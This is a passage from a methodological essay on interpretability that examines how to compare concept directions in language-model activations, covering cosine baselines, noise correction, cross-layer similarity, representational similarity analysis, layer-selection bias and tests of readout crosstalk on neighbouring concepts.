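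Such overlap can produce a false explanation of a network's behaviour. Nicolson and colleagues studied TCAV, which measures how often a small step along a concept's vector raises the network's score for a class. In the network trained on images where only triangles were red, red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class didn't depend on colour. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. They define entanglement strictly, requiring every example of the neighbour to score above every non-example on the target's CAV, which amounts to an AUROC of 1 for the neighbour. They advise checking whether related concepts have the expected cosines, for example that the vectors for regular and irregular streaks in skin lesions point in different directions, and remembering that a positive TCAV score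 may come from an entangled concept. This advice also applies to language models, but it doesn't specify how large a cosine must be to be meaningful.

### Which similarity to compute

Activations usually share a large common component. If two activations each consist of the same vector of length 10 plus a vector of length 1, and the two shorter vectors are perpendicular to the common vector and to each other, the cosine between the activations is 100/101, or 0.99. Cosines in real models can be about this high. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured a baseline cosine of 0.988 for neutral factual sentences in a Gemma-3 model, and *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found averages above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. A high cosine between the average activations for happy and interested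 texts is therefore little evidence that the model represents happiness and interest similarly.

*Code-Switching* corrects for this by subtracting the baseline cosine μ and dividing by 1 − μ. With μ = 0.988, the division turns an error of 0.001 in the cosine into an error of 0.08. Subtracting the average activation from every vector before computing cosines is more stable. Difference-in-means directions don't need this step, because subtracting one mean from the other already cancels any component common to both sets of texts.

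Centring removes the common component but leaves some directions with far more variance than others. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which concerns a test for bias in word embeddings, explains that high-variance directions dominate the cosine. Vectors can then look more similar than their meanings are, while real differences along low-variance directions barely count. Its remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that the variance is equal in every direction. For two concept directions u and v and a noise covariance Σ, the whitened cosine is

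uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Crosstalk into a projection onto u depends on the plain cosine, however unequal the noise is. When the noise is unequal, the whitened cosine determines how much unmixing weakens the signal relative to the noise. Someone who plans to use projections should therefore report the plain cosine, and someone who plans to train a readout needs both. For training a readout, Σ should come from the variation within classes, because if it also includes the differences between classes, whitening shrinks the concepts we want to compare. Whitening also magnifies estimation errors along low-variance directions, so I would not rely on it without far more texts than the plain cosine needs.

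Another option is to score a set of texts on both directions and correlate the scores. In the toy model with four equally common texts, the projections onto the happiness and interest directions have a correlation of 0.88, although the directions have a cosine of 0.6 and the two concepts are independent in the texts. The unmixing readouts have a cosine of −0.6, but their scores have a correlation of 0. A correlation therefore measures how two readouts vary together on particular texts. Like the simplest cross-concept test, it is also affected by how often the concepts really occur together in those texts. It helps show whether a second readout adds information on a given dataset, but it is a poor substitute for the cosine as a measure of how the model arranges the concepts.

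The sign of a cosine depends on which pole comes first. Reversing "warmth against coldness" to "coldness against warmth" flips the sign of its cosine with every other concept. The matrix should keep the signs, since they show whether a neighbour raises or lowers the score. Any summary should use absolute or squared values, because crosstalk of −0.6 distorts a readout as much as crosstalk of +0.6. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* summarises each concept by its average cosine with all the others. If that average keeps the signs, a concept with two neighbours at 0.6 and −0.6 scores zero, the same as a concept perpendicular to all the others.

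We can't tell from any of these numbers whether the model treats two concepts alike. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares activations for the same word in two senses, such as a river bank and a financial bank. In late layers the two activations became more similar again, but swapping one for the other still changed the model's predictions. Later layers can use a difference that hardly affects the cosine.

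### Correcting for sampling noise

An estimated direction is the true direction plus an error. In thousands of dimensions, the errors in estimates from separate texts tend to be nearly perpendicular to each other and to the concept directions. They add to an estimate's length but almost nothing to its dot product with another estimate, so they shrink cosines towards 0. If the error's squared length is ε² times that of the true direction, two independent estimates of the same direction have a cosine of about r = 1/(1 + ε²). This is the split-half agreement when each estimate uses half of the texts. Estimates of two different concepts with a true cosine of c have a cosine of about c·√(r₁·r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the values of r for the two concepts. Dividing the measured cosine by √(r₁·r₂) corrects for the shrinkage.

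Suppose the two estimates of the happiness direction have a cosine of 0.50 with each other, the two estimates of the interest direction have a cosine of 0.32, and the happiness direction from one half of the data has a cosine of 0.24 with the interest direction from the other half. The corrected cosine is 0.24/√(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.24/0.40 = 0.60. In practice, one would also average over both ways of pairing the halves and over several random splits. When the cosines between estimates of the same concept are close to 0, the division magnifies any error in the measured cosine between the two concepts, and only more data can fix this.

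For directions from the full set of texts, the agreement to use is 2r/(1 + r), because doubling the number of texts halves ε². Scherbakov and colleagues' data fit this formula. In their three main models, directions from separate sets of 250 stories per pole had median cosines of 0.988 to 0.990. From these, the formula predicts 0.994 to 0.995 for sets of 500, which is exactly what they measured.

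The correction can be large in published work. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares directions extracted from text with directions for the same concepts extracted from images. Most of the directions had a split-half agreement of at least 0.91, but in two of the three models, the agreement of the image directions for emotional and spatial concepts ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. If the agreement were 0.45 for the image direction and 0.91 for the text direction, the measured cosine between the full-sample directions would be 0.77 times its true value.

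A readout can classify well with far less data than it takes to make its direction precise enough for comparisons. Scherbakov and colleagues show this with Feature Stories, a collection of about two million stories written by two language models in five languages and ten genres. They used the collection to build directions for 1,036 concepts. They built directions from different numbers of stories and tested them on held-out stories in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b.

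| Stories per pole | Median AUROC on held-out stories | Agreement between independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

An agreement of 0.43 means that each estimate has a cosine of √0.43, or 0.66, with the true direction. Two concepts with a true cosine of 0.6 would then appear to have a cosine of 0.26. The error affects classification less because it adds noise to the scores of both classes without systematically shifting one towards the other. An AUROC of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that a cosine matrix built from the same few texts is accurate.

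Keeping matched stories in the same half probably raises the agreement a good deal, because whatever the two stories share cancels out in the subtraction. The comparison with 500 stories did this, while the smaller comparisons drew the two poles independently. Extrapolating from the agreement at 128 stories predicts about 0.98 for 500, but the error variance at the measured agreement is roughly a quarter of what that prediction implies.

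The number of texts needed varies between concepts, so each concept needs its own split-half agreement. In Feature Stories, directions converge more slowly when the two poles use similar words. Truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralisation were among the slowest 5% in every model. Without a correction for this, concepts such as honesty would look less similar to related concepts than they are. A small pilot can identify the slow concepts, since the AUROC from 8 stories per pole had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the agreement between directions from 250.

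We can also estimate the required sample size from individual pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference. If this cosine is typically 0.1, and there are enough pairs for the average to be close to the true direction, then ε² for a single pair is 1/0.1² − 1 = 99. With 100 pairs in each half, ε² falls to about 1, giving a split-half agreement of 0.5. Reaching an agreement of 0.95 would take about 1,900 pairs per half.

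Noise can also raise cosines. Suppose a researcher uses the same neutral texts as the baseline for the happiness and interest directions, and the happy, interested and neutral texts don't really differ. The happiness direction is then x − z and the interest direction is y − z, where x, y and z are independent errors of equal length. The dot product of the two directions is about the squared length of z, and the squared length of each direction is about twice that, so two directions made only of noise have a cosine of about 0.5. Splitting the data prevents this if the neutral texts are split too.

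Split-half agreement can't reveal an error that both halves share. In Feature Stories, the median cosine between directions from the two generators' stories was only about 0.87. It was about 0.92 for a held-out genre and 0.95 for a held-out language. The AUROC still stayed at 0.993 or higher in all these tests. A direction with a split-half agreement of 0.995 can therefore contain a sizeable component that comes from how one generator writes. If two concepts' directions share that component, it changes the cosine between them.

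### Baselines

The most common baseline is the cosine between two random vectors. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1 and all d axes are equivalent, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

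Almost any two concept directions pass this test. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that an absolute cosine above 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations in its models. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* divides its cosines by the random-vector standard deviation and reports them as z-scores. A high z-score can rule out that two directions are unrelated random vectors, but concept directions aren't expected to be random.

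The formula assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, whereas activations vary together along a limited number of directions. If we draw two vectors at random from a distribution with covariance Σ, their cosine has a standard deviation of roughly

√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With equal, independent variation in every dimension this is 1/√d. If 20 of 4,096 directions share half of the variance equally and the other 4,076 share the rest, it is about 0.11, seven times as large. Scherbakov and colleagues found that concept directions in Qwen3-8B do fall among the directions along which activations vary more than average.

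Their cosines are spread much more widely than the random-vector baseline predicts. They report 10.3 effective modes for the 1,036 directions in Qwen3-8B. This number is one divided by the average squared cosine, so the root-mean-square cosine is about 0.31, the same as for random vectors in about 10 dimensions. Describing 90% of the directions' variation takes 46 dimensions, but a few axes account for much of it. The largest accounts for 23.8% and runs roughly from bad to good. The next ones concern order and authenticity.

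A better baseline uses the same texts, layer and procedure as the real measurement. Shuffling the labels of the two poles and recomputing the directions many times shows what cosines can arise from sampling noise alone. Cosines between unrelated concepts show what is typical for real directions. In Feature Stories, random sets of concepts had an average cosine of about 0.07, while the average within 15 families of related concepts ranged from 0.35 to 0.76 across the three models. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero for random vectors, but less than one standard deviation above the average for real concept pairs in this collection. It would still cause crosstalk of 0.3, so a typical cosine isn't necessarily harmless.

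Averages can also make a set of directions look much less similar than it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracted directions for 500 words in Gemma3-27B by prompting the model to talk about each word and subtracting the average activation for 100 other words. The cosines between these directions had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281, compared with a standard deviation of 0.014 for random vectors in the model's 5,376 dimensions. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about 5% of pairs exceed 0.5, so a typical concept has a cosine above 0.5 with about 24 others.

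The low mean is expected, because subtracting a common average pushes the mean cosine towards zero no matter how similar individual neighbours are. Researchers should therefore report each concept's largest absolute cosines and name the neighbours involved, as well as giving the distribution for the whole set.

### Are the nearest neighbours really distinct?

In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth against coldness has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 directions in Feature Stories. Its cosine is 0.943 with empathy against indifference, 0.887 with emotional availability against withdrawal, and 0.850 with care against harm. The remaining cosines decline gradually, so no natural threshold separates its neighbours from the other directions.

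Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether such directions are distinct or just noisy estimates of a single direction. They split each concept's stories into halves of 500 per pole, computed a direction from each half, and used the agreement between them to estimate the noise in the full-sample direction. They then found the nearest other concept, taking each concept's direction from a different half so that shared noise couldn't make the two look alike. The separation between concepts and the noise are both sines of angles. For warmth and empathy, the separation is √(1 − 0.943²), or 0.33. A concept with typical split-half agreement has a full-sample agreement of about 0.997, which corresponds to a noise of 0.08, so the ratio of separation to noise would be about 4. The ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models.

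This is good evidence that every concept in the collection has its own direction, but it doesn't show that the readouts can tell the concepts apart in a text. The noise in the test is the uncertainty of an average over a thousand stories. Four times as many stories would halve that noise and double the ratio, but the crosstalk from empathy into a projection onto warmth would stay at 0.943. With equal noise in every direction, a readout that removes empathy would have nine times the noise variance of the plain projection. Whether that leaves a usable score depends on how much individual texts vary, which the test doesn't measure. The study's high AUROCs don't show that the readouts can separate similar concepts either, because they compare each concept's stories with stories about its opposite. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

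It is also unclear how much of the 0.943 comes from the model rather than the stories. Two perpendicular concepts would reach the same cosine if they agreed in 85% of the stories, which seems possible for warmth and empathy. The close agreement between the three models (a median rank correlation of 0.987 for a concept's cosines with the other 1,035) does not settle this, because the models were all given the same stories, and a correlation between warmth and empathy in those stories would have appeared in each model. The choice of stories matters at this level of similarity, since the median cosine between two generators' versions of the same concept is 0.87, lower than the cosine between warmth and empathy, although warmth may well be more stable than the median concept.

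Part of the similarity may also come from the axis that runs from bad to good. In Llama-3.1-8B, earning trust has a cosine of 0.90 with this axis and collaboration has 0.87. Geometry alone then forces their cosine with each other to be at least 0.57. To see what else two directions have in common, we can remove the axis from both and compute the cosine again. If their cosines with the axis are s and t, the result is

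(c − s·t) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²)).

For example, if trust and collaboration had a cosine of 0.80, only 0.08 would remain. That would suggest the two directions overlap mainly because both concepts are good things. But the projections would still have a crosstalk of 0.80, and a readout that ignored the axis would discard most of the signal for both concepts.

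## Comparing similarity across layers

All of these cosines come from a single layer. A model with 32 layers has 32 cosines for each pair of concepts, and two directions that nearly coincide at one layer may be far apart at another. Running the model once over the texts gives the activations at every layer, so a researcher can compute a similarity matrix for each layer with almost no extra computation.

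### Cosine against depth

The cosine between two concepts can change with depth because every layer adds something to the residual stream. A difference-in-means direction after a layer is the direction before it plus the average difference in what the layer adds to the two sets of texts. Suppose an early layer has the directions from the earlier example, p + h for happiness and p + i for interest, with a cosine of 0.5. If later layers add 2h to happy texts and 2i to interested ones, the directions become p + 3h and p + 3i, and the cosine drops to 0.1. If later layers add 2p to both instead, the cosine rises to 0.9. In both cases, the activations still contain the difference between h and i.

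A plot of the cosine against depth should also show the split-half agreement of the directions and the accuracy of the readout. The invented numbers below show why. Both concepts have the same split-half agreement, and the measured cosine is between directions from separate halves of the data.

| Layer | Split-half agreement | Measured cosine | Corrected cosine | AUROC for happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
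| 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The true cosine between the concepts stays at 0.60 through layer 20 and drops by layer 30. The measured cosines are too low in the early layers because the directions there are badly estimated, which makes the concepts appear to start out separate and merge by layer 20. Even the corrected value at layer 2 is unreliable, because dividing by 0.10 magnifies any chance error tenfold.

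Accuracy can also mislead in early layers, where activations are still close to the embeddings and a probe can do well by memorising words. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) therefore train a second probe at each layer on labels assigned at random to each word type, and subtract its score from the real probe's. When the same words recur in the training and test texts, this difference is better to plot than raw accuracy.

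### Same-layer and cross-layer cosines

A₁₂ and B₁₂ are the directions of concepts A and B at layer 12. If the two concepts' vectors have equal lengths, the cosine between A₁₂ and B₁₂ gives the crosstalk from B into a projection onto A₁₂. It doesn't measure crosstalk at any other layer, or what later layers do with the difference between the concepts.

The cosine between A₁₂ and A₂₀ measures how well a direction from one layer works at the other. If it is 0.3, projecting layer 20's activations onto A₁₂ picks up only 30% of the signal that A₂₀ would. The comparison is meaningful because all layers add to the same residual stream, so any rotation of the space would have to rotate both directions together. But a low cosine doesn't show that the model has lost the concept or changed its meaning.

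Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, give an example of how much a plain cosine between layers can miss. They showed models four words from one category, such as sports, and measured how the first three words changed the activation of the fourth. They then tried to predict this change from the average of the four words' embeddings. In gemma-2-2B, applying a single linear map to the average achieved more than 80% of the best possible score on new lists at most layers, and results were similar in four other models. A map that could only rotate the average did much worse, and the average without any map did worse still. The best possible score was a cosine of at most about 0.6, because the measured change varied with the order of the four words.

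The remaining comparison, between A₁₂ and B₂₀, mixes a difference between concepts with a difference between layers. Researchers end up making it when they read each concept at the layer where its readout works best. Suppose A and B have the same direction as each other at every layer, and A₁₂ and A₂₀ have a cosine of 0.3. Then A₁₂ and B₂₀ also have a cosine of 0.3, so the two concepts look fairly separate even though their directions are identical within each layer. The other cosines only loosely constrain this one. If A₁₂ and A₂₀ have a cosine of 0.3, and A₂₀ and B₂₀ have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine between A₁₂ and B₂₀ can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69.

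The mixed cosine doesn't measure the crosstalk between the two readouts either. When B changes, A's readout at layer 12 responds to what B adds at that layer, so the relevant cosine is between A₁₂ and B₁₂. For B's readout at layer 20, the relevant cosine is between A₂₀ and B₂₀. A study that uses different layers for different concepts should report both of these same-layer cosines.

If concepts from different layers must be compared, one can first fit a map from one layer to the other. Sakata and colleagues did this for hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan and Asia. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took child concepts from layer 12 and parent concepts from layer 21, and used eight examples to estimate a linear map that approximates how the model gets from child to parent. They then used an approximate inverse of the map to bring the parents back to layer 12, and compared them with the children there. In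 the four models they studied, the best layers for the children were between 38% and 63% of the way through the model.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer for children | Layer for parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 20 | 27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 25 | 28 |

They also used these directions to change the model's answers. To move Paris from France to Germany, for example, they subtracted the France direction and added the Germany direction at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent became more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. Because the intervention included layer 12, the effect could have come from there or from a few nearby layers, so this result doesn't show that a direction from layer 12 means the same thing at all depths.

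### Correlating whole matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues described for neuroscience in 2008, compares two layers without comparing vectors from one with vectors from the other. At each layer, we compute a matrix of cosines between the directions for the same set of concepts. We then list the entries below the diagonal of each matrix and take the Spearman (rank) correlation between the two lists. A high correlation means that the concept pairs most similar at one layer also tend to be the most similar at the other, even if every direction differs between the layers.

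RSA compares only the ranks of the cosines, so it doesn't measure how much the concepts overlap. Suppose three concepts have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at layer 10, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at layer 20. The rank correlation between the layers is 1, even though every cosine has fallen by 0.6. RSA therefore can't replace the curves for individual pairs.

The usual p-value for this correlation is too small because the pairs of concepts aren't independent. Twenty concepts give 190 pairs, but each concept appears in 19 of them. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the concept names in one matrix, which moves its rows and columns together, and recomputing the correlation. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of correlations at least as high as the real one, counting the real one among them. Four concepts have only 24 orderings, so p can't go below about 0.04.

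The test can reject only the hypothesis that the two arrangements are unrelated. We rarely doubt that nearby layers have related arrangements, since the later layer contains everything in the earlier one. It helps to know how high the correlation could have been, which we can estimate by splitting the texts in half and correlating two matrices from the same layer, one from each half. Matrices for different layers should also come from different halves. Otherwise, an accidental link between two concepts in the texts will appear in both matrices and raise the correlation.

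Lepori and colleagues used RSA on gemma-2-2B to compare category directions, computed from average embeddings, with the changes that single four-word lists caused at later layers. The correlation was 0.42 at one middle layer, and a permutation test gave p < 0.05 at every layer. The 108 categories used for this model form 5,778 pairs, so even a very weak correlation could be significant. A correlation of 0.42 shows that the model partly recovers the arrangement of the categories from four examples. Some of the scatter must come from word order, but it is hard to say how much.

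RSA can also compare a layer's matrix with one that represents a hypothesis. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built 1,050 prompts that illustrate seven relations, such as antonym and translation, in three formats: English questions, questions in another language and multiple choice. Their hypothesis matrix contains a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they correlated this matrix with the cosines between the head's outputs for each pair of prompts. They also made a second matrix that records whether the prompts in each pair share a format, open-ended or multiple choice.

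The two scores have different maximums. If a share s of the pairs are labeled 1, the Spearman correlation is highest when all of these pairs have higher cosines than the rest, and it then equals √(3s(1 − s)). About 14% of the pairs share a relation and 56% share a question type, so the maximum is 0.60 for relation and 0.86 for question type. A score of 0.5 would therefore be close to the maximum for relation but well below it for question type.

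In Llama 3.1 70B, the summed outputs of the heads with the largest effect on the model's answers grouped prompts by format. These vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 within a format type, but were nearly perpendicular when the same relation appeared in open-ended and multiple-choice form. Opiełka and colleagues also summed the outputs of the heads with the highest relation scores, and these vectors grouped prompts by relation, partly because the heads were chosen for doing so. Steering on separate prompts gives better evidence, since vectors for "antonym" from all three formats pushed the model from the French word for "salty" towards "sweet". The two kinds of head occur at similar depths, but in each of the four models they shared at most 4 of their top 20. A matrix for a whole layer can therefore combine components that arrange the same concepts quite differently.

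### Word senses and depth

The most detailed layer-by-layer numbers come from the comparison of word senses by Scott and colleagues. These numbers are for activations on single words, which are noisier than averaged concept directions. The table shows the study's distances for words with unrelated senses, converted to cosines. The values are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
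|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 64 layers | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

In all three models, the senses are furthest apart in the middle layers, but the difference between the next-word predictions computed for them from each layer keeps growing through the last layer.

Scott and colleagues caution that the angle between activations doesn't determine whether a linear readout can separate the senses. Suppose the two senses have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. If later layers add 10 to the first number of each, the cosine rises to 0.995, but a readout of the second number still separates them equally well. The researchers trained no probes, so we don't know whether the senses are harder to read from the late layers they studied.

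Their other caveat is that they used raw cosines, without subtracting a baseline for directions that all activations share. They argue that this matters little because earlier work found activations in such models to be most alike in the middle layers, which would hide a separation there rather than create one. They also cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues that corrected for the baseline and still found that the separation rises and then falls in the Llama and Qwen families.

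But their control experiment suggests that the middle layers may separate contexts in general, rather than senses in particular. In Llama, they measured the distance (one minus the cosine) between activations for a word that kept its meaning while the sentence changed order, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". This distance also peaked in the middle layers, at 0.22, compared with 0.11 in early layers and 0.19 in late ones. Subtracting it from the distance between senses, which is a crude correction, leaves 0.37 in early layers, 0.32 in middle layers and 0.29 in late layers, with no peak in the middle.

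The sentences cause a further problem. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so "pen" must have the same activation in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which are one of the pairs. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue also comes after the ambiguous word. If the measurements were taken at the word itself, as the paper describes, some of the distances reflect preceding words that have little to do with the sense. I would therefore treat the rise and fall as a plausible pattern for these models and not assume that happiness and interest follow it.

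### Choosing a layer

Reporting only the best of 32 layers can make two concepts look easier to tell apart than they are. Suppose a happiness readout can't distinguish happy texts from interested ones at any layer, so its true AUROC is always 0.5. With 50 texts of each kind, the measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.058. If the errors at the 32 layers were independent, the best layer would have an AUROC of 0.62 on average, and there would be an 81% chance that at least one layer passed a one-sided test at the 5% level.

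Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which weakens the effect without removing it. If the 32 layers behave like 8 independent ones, the best AUROC averages 0.58 and the chance of a false positive is 34%.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of texts and test it on another. The expected AUROC in the example is then 0.5 again, whichever layer is chosen. The direction should come from a third set or from the texts used to choose the layer, but never from the test texts. If there are too few texts to split, one can test all layers and correct for their number. Dividing the 5% significance level by 32, the number of layers, raises the AUROC that a layer must exceed from about 0.60 to 0.67. This correction is too strict when layers are correlated. A permutation test accounts for the correlation by repeatedly shuffling the texts' labels, recomputing the AUROC at every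 layer and recording the highest value. The best layer's AUROC with the real labels must then exceed the 95th percentile of those values.

Choosing the layer with the lowest cosine has the same problem. If the true cosine is 0.60 at every layer and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the lowest of 32 estimates will be about 0.50. Poorly estimated directions also have low cosines in every sample, so the search tends to pick the layers with the worst estimates, and new data can't correct this. The search should therefore cover only layers with good split-half agreement and use corrected cosines. The report should also show the cosine at every layer, so that readers can see whether the chosen layer is typical of its neighbours.

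Published studies differ in how well they guard against selection. Sakata and colleagues searched for the layers and map rank that gave the best average of accuracy and intervention success. They report those same two scores and describe no separate validation set. Their scores are probably somewhat too high, though a search over a few dozen settings is unlikely to explain their 0.26 lead over a standard classifier in sorting people by profession. Scott and colleagues set the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after seeing their first results, which makes a clear peak in the middle more likely. For Llama and Qwen, they also used a test that treats every layer of every word pair as an independent observation, so their very small p-values overstate the evidence.

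Lepori and colleagues chose each model's layer by cross-validation on the training lists and plotted the results for all layers. They then used the map from the chosen layer for a different task, predicting how a list changes the probability of the next word. They hadn't chosen the layer for its success at this task, so the choice couldn't inflate the result. The map predicted the changes better than plain embeddings did in three of the five models, equally well in one and worse in the other.

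## Testing and improving a readout on neighbouring concepts

A cosine matrix shows which neighbours could disturb a readout. Finding out whether they do requires testing the readout on texts and measuring something other than accuracy on the target. In Klein's earlier example, the scores T and T + αN both have an AUROC of 1 for any α between 0 and 1, because every text with the target scores at least 1 and every text without it scores at most α.

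In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed how far accuracy can mislead in an image network. For each of 148 concepts, such as horse, they trained a probe and collected 50 images that it wrongly classified as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Although the second probes were trained without any images of their concepts, they averaged 74% accuracy on them, compared with 81% for the original probes. The two probes for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sink and toilet. Some of this resemblance comes from choosing images by their score on the first probe, which selects for whatever that probe measures. The false positives also suggest which neighbouring concepts to test. For example, the probe for "car" appeared to respond to roads and vegetation.

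### The neighbour's AUROC at a fixed target

The easiest test, introduced earlier, needs only texts labelled for both concepts. It measures the readout's AUROC for the neighbour separately among texts with the target and texts without it. Klein summarises the two results as their average distance from 0.5, which is 0 for a readout with no crosstalk and 0.5 for one that perfectly separates texts with the neighbour from those without it in both groups.

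The result is hard to interpret if the texts are not separated into groups. Let β be the share of texts with the neighbour that have the target, minus the share of texts without the neighbour that have it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the target's label alone predicts the neighbour with an AUROC of ½ + |β|/2, which is 0.80 in the earlier example of happy and interested texts. If a happiness score predicts interest with an AUROC above 0.80, it must contain something about interest beyond happiness, but a score with an AUROC at or below 0.80 may contain it too.

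The fixed-target AUROC also has weaknesses. It measures crosstalk relative to noise, so a noiseless score of T + 0.01N gets 1, the worst possible result, while a crosstalk of 0.6 with a noise standard deviation of 3 gives only 0.56. One should therefore also report how far the neighbour moves the average score, as a fraction of the gap between the target's two classes. The target's strength can also vary within a yes-or-no label. If interested happy texts tend to be happier than other happy texts, a perfect happiness readout will appear to respond to interest. Averaging AUROCs can hide opposite effects, since 0.7 and 0.3 average to 0.5. Averaging their distances from 0.5 instead, as Klein does, prevents this, but then chance deviations in small samples can't cancel either.

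It is unclear how much leakage is too much. Instead of setting a threshold, Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a score predicts its intended outcome significantly better than one it should not predict. The procedure converts the score into a calibrated probability for each outcome, then compares the prediction errors item by item. This test is lenient for a concept readout, because a readout equal to T + 0.6N predicts T much better than it predicts N and would pass despite the leakage.

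Calibration doesn't fully remove the effect of unequal base rates either. In Coston's law-school example, 93% of applicants are in one racial group. A score with no information about race, calibrated to predict it, has a log loss of 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that splits evenly. A model could therefore fail the test when compared against race even if its score doesn't predict race. Coston treats any failure as inconclusive, which seems right. Someone who applies the test to concepts should use texts in which both concepts are equally common.

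### Cases where the target and neighbour disagree

The next test computes the AUROC for the target using only texts that contain exactly one of the two concepts. For the happiness readout, it compares texts that express happiness but not interest with texts that express interest but not happiness. In the earlier model with a noise of 0.3, a plain projection has an AUROC of 0.88 when the cosine is 0.5 and 0.59 when it is 0.9.

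Such texts are scarce when the two concepts usually agree, but they are useful because a readout can score very differently on them than on ordinary test texts. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the best readout of the opinion of the service in the model Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.966 on test reviews where the opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time, as in the training reviews. Readouts within 0.01 of that AUROC scored between 0.44 and 0.69 on reviews where the two opinions disagreed. Klein also trained toxicity readouts on comments in which toxicity and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people usually went together. The most accurate ones scored below 0.5 on comments with only one of the two, so they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

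A good result on this test is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a readout with crosstalk can still do well. Without noise, a score of T + 0.6N ranks every disagreeing pair correctly, since text with only the target scores 1 and text with only the neighbour scores 0.6. Negative crosstalk is even harder to catch because it improves the result. The score T − αN widens the gap between the two kinds of text to 1 + α, and the score −N separates them perfectly even though it does not depend on the target. Klein therefore calls the measure a stress test. Anyone using it to choose among readouts should also check the fixed-target AUROC, which reveals crosstalk of either sign.

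### Edits that change only the neighbour

Both tests compare different texts, which may differ in length, topic or anything else that correlates with the neighbour. Editing a text to change only the neighbour avoids this problem. Klein divides the resulting average change in the score by the average score gap between texts with and without the target, computed on data where target and neighbour are independent. A positive ratio means the score moved in the direction the training correlation would predict. For a projection onto u in the earlier model, this ratio is the crosstalk c.

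The ratio needs three companions:

- The average size of the change, ignoring its sign, because edits that raise some scores and lower others can average to zero.
- The change from placebo edits, such as replacing a neutral word with a synonym, because any rewriting moves the score a little.
- The change from edits that flip the target, because a readout that responds to nothing would also ignore the neighbour.

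Writing the edits takes a lot of work, and checking them is harder than it looks. Klein had a language model remove negations from product reviews while keeping the strength of the opinion. Changing "not good" to "bad" removes the negation but makes the opinion harsher, so even a perfect readout of opinion should give a more negative score. Removing a negation did shift the scores towards a more negative opinion, even when opinion and negation were independent in the training data, which suggests that the edits made opinions harsher.

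### Klein's comparison of accurate readouts

Klein applied all three tests to readouts in the models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At seven depths in each model, Klein fitted a difference in means, logistic regression with five strengths of regularisation, and partial least squares with four different numbers of directions. Partial least squares builds a readout from a few directions that vary with the target. This gave 70 readouts per model and setting, each fitted on three training samples. They used activations averaged over a text's tokens, without labels for the neighbour. Another 35 readouts, described below, used these labels.

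The table covers readouts trained with 90% agreement between target and neighbour, and includes only those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. It gives the range of shifts caused by editing only the neighbour, as a fraction of the gap between the target's classes.

| Target and neighbour | Edits accepted | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service, opinion of food (restaurant reviews) | 86 of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
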